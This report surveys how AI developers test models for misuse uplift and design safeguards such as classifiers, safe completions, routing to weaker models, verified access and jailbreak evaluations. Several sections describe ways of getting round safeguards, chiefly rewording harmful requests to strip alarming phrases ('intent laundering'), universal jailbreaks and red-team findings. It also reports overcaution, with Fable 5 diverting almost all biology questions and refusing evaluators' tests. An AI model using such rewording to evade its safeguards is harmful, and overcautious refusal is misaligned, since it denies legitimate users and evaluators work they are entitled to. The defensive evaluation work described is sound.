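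To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a previous trial, 10 people using Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 may have scored better than its successor because its group had four days instead of three, or because the groups were small.

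### Mythos Preview and hacking

Tests of hacking ability resemble real misuse more closely, because a model can carry out many of the steps itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

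The Institute also built a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the results probably understate what it could do with a higher limit.

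The simulation had no defenders watching the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Repeated attempts are also less useful against real defenders, since a failed attack may warn them.

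*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated finding weaknesses in software from exploiting them. It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

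Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests. The Institute had also reported that Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. According to Epoch, the version released to partners in April later completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

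The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's partner programme provided up to $100 million in credits, and a large increase in searching would have found more vulnerabilities even with older models. In curl, a heavily checked open-source project, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in producing fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That advantage could still matter a great deal, because people have to check whatever the model reports.

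### Fraud and persuasion

Tests of fraud and persuasion have a different problem, which is that success depends on how another person reacts. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models already score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated. The score doesn't show whether simulated voters are much easier to persuade than real ones, or harder.

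Researchers can test persuasion on real people without much danger. They can ask volunteers for their opinions before and after a conversation, then explain the experiment. Hong and colleagues list persuasion among the subjects in which controlled trials of AI have already been informative.

Fraud is harder to test in this way, because volunteers who expect a scam are more suspicious than usual. Researchers could ask employees to agree to receive harmless test messages at unannounced times over several months, some written by people with AI and some by people without it. Comparing how often employees follow a link in the two sets of messages would measure uplift for that kind of message. It would not show how much money a fraudster could steal, since a bank might still stop the payment.

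### Whether scores predict harm

This dispute centres on two biology trials of novices. Models of broadly the same generation more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks in one trial, but produced no clear increase in completed laboratory work in the other.

People who doubt that high scores mean danger point to tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by watching and practising, such as recognising healthy cells under a microscope. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

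The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a misuser would have to obtain, probably without attracting attention. In Amazon's trial, nobody carried out the plans, so the graders could only estimate whether the plans would work. The participants played attackers described in a one-page profile, and may not have thought or persisted as a real attacker would.

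Others worry that trials underestimate the danger because their results go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By November 2026, the models described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) could formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

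The other main concern is under-elicitation, which means that participants get less out of a model than it can offer. In the computer-based trial, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, against 0.253 for the assisted novices. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A criminal with months to practise might get much more out of the same model. However, the people who used AI most in the laboratory were no more successful at growing cells, so using it more is evidently not enough.

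Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using AI for an exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists. The exercise had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of this was due to the model.

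Laboratory robots could make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. In the work on *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. This was one step, done under controlled conditions, and a misuser would need access to such a robot.

The evidence on novices doing physical work with 2025 models favours the sceptics. It does not justify assuming that a model released in late 2026 is safe, especially when used by someone with training. Test scores are a better guide for hacking, where the main uncertainty is how well the target is defended. A developer that relies on a trial should therefore record which model, people and steps it covered, and repeat it when any of these changes substantially.

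### Categories without a useful capability test

For some misuse categories, even a perfect uplift trial would reveal little. If 95% of people can already write a passable spam message with the tools they have, a new model can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points.

Spam is harmful, and a model may add to the harm by letting one person send a million different messages instead of a thousand identical ones. The useful measurements are therefore of cost and volume, such as how much a spammer pays per message and how many messages get past email filters.

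Anyone who can use an image tool built for the purpose can already make sexual images of real people without their consent. A realistic test could mean making such an image, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute gives as an example of a test that may be too dangerous or unethical to run. The developer of an image generator can instead assume that the system is able to make these images and focus on testing whether it blocks requests for them.

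## Designing safeguards for each category

Once a developer knows or assumes that a model could help with some kind of misuse, the developer has to decide how the model should respond when somebody asks for that help. The name of the category isn't enough to decide this. "Stalking" is a reasonable heading for a usage policy, but a model that learned only to avoid the subject would refuse to help the victims of stalkers.

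### From a heading to a working rule

The company starts with a written policy on what the model may produce. A policy on stalking might forbid helping anyone secretly locate or monitor another adult, but allow helping people detect and stop such monitoring. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI writes such a specification for each of its safety categories and uses it throughout safety training.

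Policy staff then write examples on both sides of the line. The most useful examples are close to it:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| How can I find a tracker hidden in my car? | Answer |
| How do I track my company's delivery vans? | Answer, and mention telling the drivers |
| How do stalkers usually find someone's new address? | Give an overview that helps a victim take precautions |
| Which app copies my girlfriend's messages without her noticing? | Refuse, and explain why |

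Staff who write such a table soon find questions that the policy left open, such as whether a parent may read a sixteen-year-old's messages.

A few dozen examples are not enough to train a filter, so developers generate many more. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic trained filters on synthetic data based on a "constitution", a set of written rules for which content to allow or block. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

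The trained filter scores each conversation, and the system acts on scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent people. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their filters so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

Finally, the company decides what happens to the account. A single question about a girlfriend's messages may deserve only a refusal, but the company should probably review the account of somebody who asks it in twenty different ways over a week.

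Some categories need more detailed rules than others. Sexual images of children are always prohibited, so a filter can block them whatever the user's reasons. Hacking and toxicology are dual use, so the right response depends on the context and on how much detail the user wants. Other uses are permitted but monitored. For example, a company has no reason to refuse a request for one political leaflet, but it may want to investigate a new account that requests 50,000 versions overnight.

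### Training the model to respond safely

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model and works well on direct requests in almost any category. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes such safeguards as often brittle, because a model that declines a request will often comply with a reworded version.

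Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model received two requests for the same technical figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began with a question about how to light the compound. It had learned to judge requests by the user's apparent intent rather than by the danger of the answer.

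OpenAI used an alternative called safe completion in GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. For illegal activities, the test is whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to causing harm. The model can give a broad overview of well-known methods to someone who asks how car thieves work, but it should refuse even that if the user announces a harmful purpose.

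During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a useful alternative. These invented scores are for a request to break into a particular kind of router:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
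| Detailed hints | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| An overview of the weakness and how to fix it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The overview gets the highest reward, so training pushes the model towards it. However, the detailed hints also get a higher reward than a bare refusal, so the result depends heavily on how severely the graders mark borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

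The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in how they were trained for safety. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence that the method makes a model more useful without making it less safe overall, but much of the large safety gain from o3 to GPT-5 may come from other changes.

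Safe completions suit biology and hacking, where the harm depends on detail. They are unsuitable for sexual images of children, because no partial version is acceptable, and they do little about a fraudster's letter that looks like ordinary business correspondence. A patient user might also collect many permitted overviews and piece them together. Researchers have since tried to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model while it is running so that it still refuses what it should, but explains why and offers something constructive.

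### Filters around the model

Developers can change the rules for classifiers, the filters on a model's input and output, without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for instance, describes writing a different constitution, or set of rules, for dangerous chemistry and training new filters from it. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, the paper's filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

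That system checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer in context as the model writes it. The new filter was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

Screening conversations with a simpler check first reduces the computing needed. The option that needs the least is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes. The probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter, and the system then combines the two scores.

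| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the answer in context | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| A probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

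The last figure in the table is imprecise because it is based on one weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a single method that made the system with the probe give detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Classifiers work best for narrow, severe categories with recognisable content, such as weapons. They can also fix a newly discovered weakness quickly. In June 2026, the U.S. government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of a jailbreak. When the models returned in July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

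### How often a flag is right

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse of a particular kind. Its filter catches 95% of the misuse, or 95 requests, and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, or about 5,000 requests.

misuse flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

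More than 98% of the flags are wrong, because innocent requests outnumber misuse by about 10,000 to 1. Now suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged requests only, which keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false alarms:

| | After the filter | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 95 | 90 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.9% | 47% |
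| Time to review every flag, at three minutes each | 255 hours | 9.5 hours |

The second check improves the odds enormously, at the price of letting five more cases of misuse through.

Whether 47% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. It is probably fine for blocking an answer, since only one innocent request in 10,000 is blocked and the user can reword it. For biological weapons, a company might even block on the filter alone and accept 5,000 false alarms. Having people review every request the filter flags would be impractical, because a service with 100 million requests a day would need 25,500 hours of review daily. The second check would reduce that to 950 hours, which would still require more than 100 full-time reviewers.

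Automatic bans would be a mistake at either stage. If every request came from a different account, banning every account flagged by the second check would close 100 innocent accounts along with 90 guilty ones. Waiting for several flags helps less than one might expect, because some innocent users are flagged more often than others. A toxicologist who asks suspicious-sounding questions every working day could collect more flags than a poisoner who asks twice. Before an account is closed, somebody should read the conversations and look for other evidence, such as a stolen payment card. The customer should also be able to appeal.

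The calculation also assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the filter's mistakes. If both react to the word "toxin", the second will repeat far more than 2% of the filter's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate filter made more independent errors than two separate filters, which helps explain why the combination worked well. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, or 500 in a million. If 100 in a million were misuse, at most a fifth of those refusals could have been right.

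The true rate of misuse is hard to know because filters miss some of it. The rate also varies a lot between services. On a service where one request in 100 is misuse, about 66% of the example filter's flags would be correct without a second check.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

A company can tolerate more false alarms if each one inconveniences the user less. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request about certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, a less capable model answers it. At launch this model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Customers can instead choose to have flagged requests refused, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold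 Mythos!*.

Anthropic set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and said they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A company that refused close to that share of requests outright would soon lose customers. The routing also worked as Anthropic intended for hacking, since Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 with its safeguards performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

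The thresholds for biology were much too low at first, so the system diverted almost all biology questions. Even after a later correction, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic had a serious reason for caution, since its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Dangerous biology is also hard to separate from beneficial research. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

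*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind the biology classifier in August and cut diverted requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now get through far more often, while virology and toxicology remain restricted. The correction shows that written rules are useful because staff can revise them in weeks.

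Routing questions to a weaker model is only as safe as that model, so the company has to reassess the routing whenever it replaces the model. By August, the diverted questions were going to Opus 5.

The company must also decide whether to tell users when a safeguard changes a response. Anthropic initially planned to make Fable 5's answers to requests for help developing advanced AI less effective without telling users. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after strong criticism, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A notice helps misusers learn which wording triggers the safeguard, but without one, an honest engineer could spend days searching her own work for a fault that the safeguard caused.

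### Verified access

When a defender and an attacker could send the same request, knowing who the customer is may help more than examining the request further. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The company then offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

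Tiered access suits security testing and some laboratory research, where employers and professional records can confirm what a person does. It doesn't suit preventing fraud, because people who write convincing emails for legitimate reasons have no particular credential to check. It should never unlock content that is always prohibited.

Verification can fail because an approved customer may employ someone dishonest or have its password stolen. The AI company therefore needs to keep monitoring verified accounts, and it should lift only the restrictions that would block the customer's work. For example, a bank's security team may need help attacking the bank's own network, but it has no obvious need for help with viruses that infect people.

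Smaller applicants may also have trouble proving who they are. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for her, although attackers would be very interested in her code. A company could accept other evidence, such as a public record of past fixes, and offer limited access while it checks.

### When the harm comes after the answer

A refusal works when the misuser needs the model's answer and can't easily get it elsewhere. Political impersonation often doesn't meet this condition. The New Hampshire callers needed a short script, an imitation of President Biden's voice and a list of phone numbers. If a chatbot had refused to write the script, they could have written it themselves in five minutes.

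The script also need not contain anything a filter would recognise as harmful. A campaign volunteer, a satirist and a fraudster could all ask for a short speech about voting in a president's style. The deception happens later, when a voter answers the phone and believes the president is speaking, and by then the company whose AI system wrote the text cannot intervene.

The safeguards therefore have to cover the later steps. A voice-cloning company can require proof of consent and block the voices of well-known politicians by default. It can also add an inaudible mark to its recordings so that others can identify them as synthetic, though this doesn't help with recordings from tools that leave out the mark. Telephone companies can look for thousands of similar calls from one source, and election officials can quickly publish a correction. The chatbot's developer can still help by limiting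 bulk requests and sharing what it learns about a campaign.

The same reasoning applies to the fraudster who asks for a letter about a landlord's new bank account. A bank that checks whether the name on the account matches the landlord's will prevent more theft than a chatbot that refuses to write the letter.

### Safeguards for models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights removes some of these layers and weakens others:

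| Layer | Categories it suits | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Those that need specialised knowledge, such as biological weapons | It stays, but others can train the knowledge back in |
| Refusals and safe completions | Blunt requests, and subjects where the harm depends on detail | Others can remove them with further training |
| Input and output classifiers | Severe misuse with recognisable content | They are gone unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
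| Verified access | Professional dual-use work, such as security testing | It is gone |
| Account limits and bans | Repeated or large-scale misuse, such as spam and fraud | They are gone, except on services that host the model |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that platforms hosting models set terms of service and report signs of misuse, and that app stores add safeguards to models that people can use directly in the store. These measures affect only people who use a hosted copy.

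Filtering the training data is attractive for open models because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

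Moonshot then measured the effect, which few developers have done publicly. In its test, models had up to three attempts per task to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still very capable at hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

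Data filtering works less well against hacking, probably because hacking overlaps too much with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it has learned most of what it needs to exploit one. Filtering should work better where the dangerous knowledge is narrow and rarely appears elsewhere, as with some details of weapons production. It does little against fraud, because a company can't remove persuasive writing from the training data and still sell a useful chatbot.

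Moonshot defended the release with a marginal-risk argument. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people check old software that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

British tests make the release look riskier. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the two models did about equally well at attacking simulated company networks. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to bypass, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The networks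 had no active defenders, and ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Still, Moonshot had given everyone roughly the ability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted customers about five months earlier.

A developer of open models therefore has to make its most important safety decision before release. It can test the filtered model, have specialists try to train the missing abilities back in, and offer the model only through its own service if the retrained version is too dangerous. If it holds the weights back, it can still publish them later.

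### Costs to legitimate users

Safeguards can obstruct the people who check whether a model is safe. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or diverted them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, ProgramBench, it diverted all of them. Outsiders then had to rely more on the developer's own results, which is a poor way to judge a model whose risks are disputed. Developers can reasonably reply that exempting anyone who claims to be a researcher would also exempt misusers. Exempting only verified evaluators would address most of that concern, provided the developer can't withdraw the exemption after an unwelcome result.

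Investigating repeated misuse also reduces privacy, because a company can't do it without keeping some record of what people asked. Some of Fable 5's evaluators withheld their confidential test questions because of Anthropic's new data retention policy. For the same reason, an ordinary user might hesitate to ask about an abortion or a violent husband. The usual defence is that automated filters scan most conversations and people see very few. This is more convincing when the company keeps only flagged conversations, deletes them after a fixed period and limits which staff can open them. But if 98% of the flags are false alarms, most of the conversations kept will be innocent people's, so a more accurate filter also protects privacy.

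Filters can also restrict legitimate speech. A rule against imitating politicians will stop some comedians, and a rule against extremist material may stop a historian who wants a propaganda leaflet translated. Companies answer that customers can go elsewhere. Someone who wants a joke can, but the answer is less convincing if the main providers all adopt similar rules. A narrower rule on imitation would allow obvious parody and forbid imitations meant to pass as real. But it would let some deceptive recordings through, because a user can promise to label a recording as parody and then remove the label.

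## Testing whether safeguards stop misuse

A safeguard evaluation measures how much misuse gets past a model's safeguards and how many legitimate users they block, whereas a capability evaluation usually measures what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute published principles for safeguard evaluations in February 2025, and developers now report some version of these tests with most major releases.

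### Setting the terms of the test

Nobody can test the claim that a model has "strong safeguards". A testable claim says who is attacking, with what access, for how long, and what they would have to obtain. These terms should differ between categories, as in this invented plan for a chatbot:

| | Biological weapons | Secretly monitoring a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Forty hours of effort yields no detailed help with any critical step | Ordinary users get no working instructions, even after rewording the request |
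| Attacker | An expert in defeating safeguards | Someone with no special skill |
| Access | A normal account and a description of the filters | A normal account |
| Time | 40 hours each | 15 minutes each |
| Tasks | Harmless stand-ins for the steps in the threat profile | Requests based on real cases |
| Success | An answer nearly as useful as the unrestricted model's | A named tool or set-up steps |
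| Legitimate requests to include | Questions from students and vaccine researchers | Questions from people checking their own phones |

The attacker in the first column is more skilled than the novice in a typical threat profile, because a novice can use a jailbreak that somebody else found. A jealous boyfriend probably won't look for one, so the second test can use ordinary people.

Developers can also give testers much more access than any customer has. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. Testers with this much help find weaknesses faster than an outsider would, so it is less alarming when they succeed and more reassuring when they fail.

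If the developer doesn't define in advance what counts as a successful jailbreak, people will argue about it afterwards. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. One way to reduce such disputes is to grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer), as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The tester chooses a passing grade before testing starts.

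### Attack success and over-refusal

Most results come down to two rates:

attack success rate = harmful attempts that obtained the forbidden help / all harmful attempts

over-refusal rate = legitimate requests refused / all legitimate requests

Neither means much alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Averages across categories are risky too. Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 harmful requests, along with a set of legitimate ones:

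| Category | Harmful requests | Answered, old version | Answered, new version | Over-refusal, old version | Over-refusal, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 20 (5%) | 4 (1%) | 2% | 2% |
| Harassment | 300 | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) | 3% | 3% |
| Hacking | 200 | 10 (5%) | 2 (1%) | 3% | 12% |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 4% | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 39 (3.9%) | | |

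The overall attack success rate fell from 5% to 3.9%, which could make the new version look safer even though it is six times as likely to answer a request about biological weapons. It improved on hacking, but it also refuses four times as many legitimate security questions.

Giving each category equal weight would reveal the problem here, since the new version's average would be 8.25%. But with 15 categories, 14 of them at 1%, this average would be only 2.9%. A company should therefore set a separate limit for each severe category and not let good results elsewhere offset a failure to meet it.

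### Specialised detectors and general models

Many companies that build on somebody else's model buy or download a separate detector to screen what users type. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested whether these detectors work. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts in 11 categories, divided into harmless, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 prompts that use known jailbreaks from three families. The researchers compared specialised detectors with general language models that they simply asked to label each prompt as harmful or not.

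| Detector | Plainly worded harmful prompts caught | Jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 (general) | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
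| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table labels the two detection columns the other way round, but its text and its results by category fit the order used here.)

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but almost none of the harmful requests that were stated plainly. It had evidently learned to recognize jailbreak wording, which a blunt question about making a bomb doesn't contain. The makers may have partly intended this, since a company could reasonably use one tool for jailbreak wording and another for harmful subjects. A customer who bought only the first would still have very little protection.

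Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends mainly on general ability. The "bitter lesson" of their title is an older idea in AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Their evidence supports this for the products they tested, but the gap between specialised products and general models is not always large. NeMo, which itself runs on a general model, scored 0.820 overall and Mistral Large scored 0.825, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4 did the first round of labelling on the prompts, which might favour its own results, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline labels and the researchers kept a separate set for testing GPT-4.

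The results by category are more useful to a developer than the ranking. GPT-4 caught every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 70% of those for disinformation and 30% of those for harmful expert advice. But each category had only about 30 harmful prompts, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a worrying miss rate. A detector that misses one request in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

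The general models also answered many requests that they had correctly labelled as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 30% of these and Mistral Large more than half. Having a model check each request before answering might therefore help, though it would mean running the model twice. All these models are old now, and the researchers had no access to the filters that the largest developers use internally. The benchmark also covers only single text prompts, not answers or longer conversations.

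### Harmful intent or alarming words

Public test sets are also unrealistic, because people who mean harm rarely announce it. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests on which researchers have based many others. The requests are full of phrases like "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", so a model could score well by reacting to these phrases without recognising the purpose of the request.

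The sets are also repetitive. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another one by a strict similarity measure. By a looser measure, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample from a set of school mathematics problems. If safeguards refuse 50 slightly different wordings of one request, that counts as 50 successes.

Golchin and Wetter then had a language model remove the alarming language while keeping each request's purpose and details. They gave the original and rewritten requests to ten models, and another model judged whether each answer was both unsafe and practical.

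| Test set | Average attack success, original wording | Average attack success, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

When the researchers let the system revise its failed attempts, its success rate rose to between 90% and 100% on every model they studied, including ones with a reputation for safety.

How much the answers would really help is debatable. The rewriting changed the setting of some requests, so an answer might be rated unsafe but be hard to apply to the original task, and a model judged whether the answers were practical. But even if half the successes were useless, the attack success rate on AdvBench would still have risen more than tenfold. A low rate on a public set of bluntly worded requests is therefore weak evidence of safety. The BELLS results for plainly worded prompts call for some of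 the same caution, because many of those prompts come from public sets.

A better test set would use wording from real misuse that the developer has detected, with private details removed, and include some requests kept out of training. It should also pair harmful requests with legitimate ones that are worded similarly. If a model refuses both requests in a pair, it is probably reacting to the subject.

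### When another model marks the answers

Reading 100,000 answers by hand is impractical, so developers usually have a model grade them. As with filters, even a small error rate can greatly distort the result when few misuse attempts succeed. Suppose the tested model gives harmful help in 10 of 1,000 attempts. If the grader spots 9 of these and wrongly marks 2% of the other 990 answers as harmful, or about 20, it counts about 29 harmful answers instead of 10.

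measured attack success rate = (9 + 20) / 1,000 = 2.9%

The true rate is 1%. People can read the 29 flagged answers and discard the mistakes, but to find the missed one they would also have to sample from the 971 that passed.

Graders can also disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues scored harmful output with two automated methods, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.41. They also cite research in which jailbreaks reduced the quality of a model's answers by up to 92%, and other work in which many apparently successful jailbreaks had produced made-up content. A grader that checks only whether the model complied would count a made-up recipe as a dangerous one.

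Grading also changes over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers not to compare its scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because the company revises its policies, test sets and graders. To show progress, a company has to rerun the old model under the new grader, as OpenAI does for some comparisons.

### How long it takes an expert

Human testers, unlike fixed test sets, can adapt to a model's answers. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, and a bounty programme pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Participants in both search for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests.

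The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the loss of quality that Ma and colleagues mention doesn't always protect anyone. But the effort required had increased for biological misuse, where an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later.

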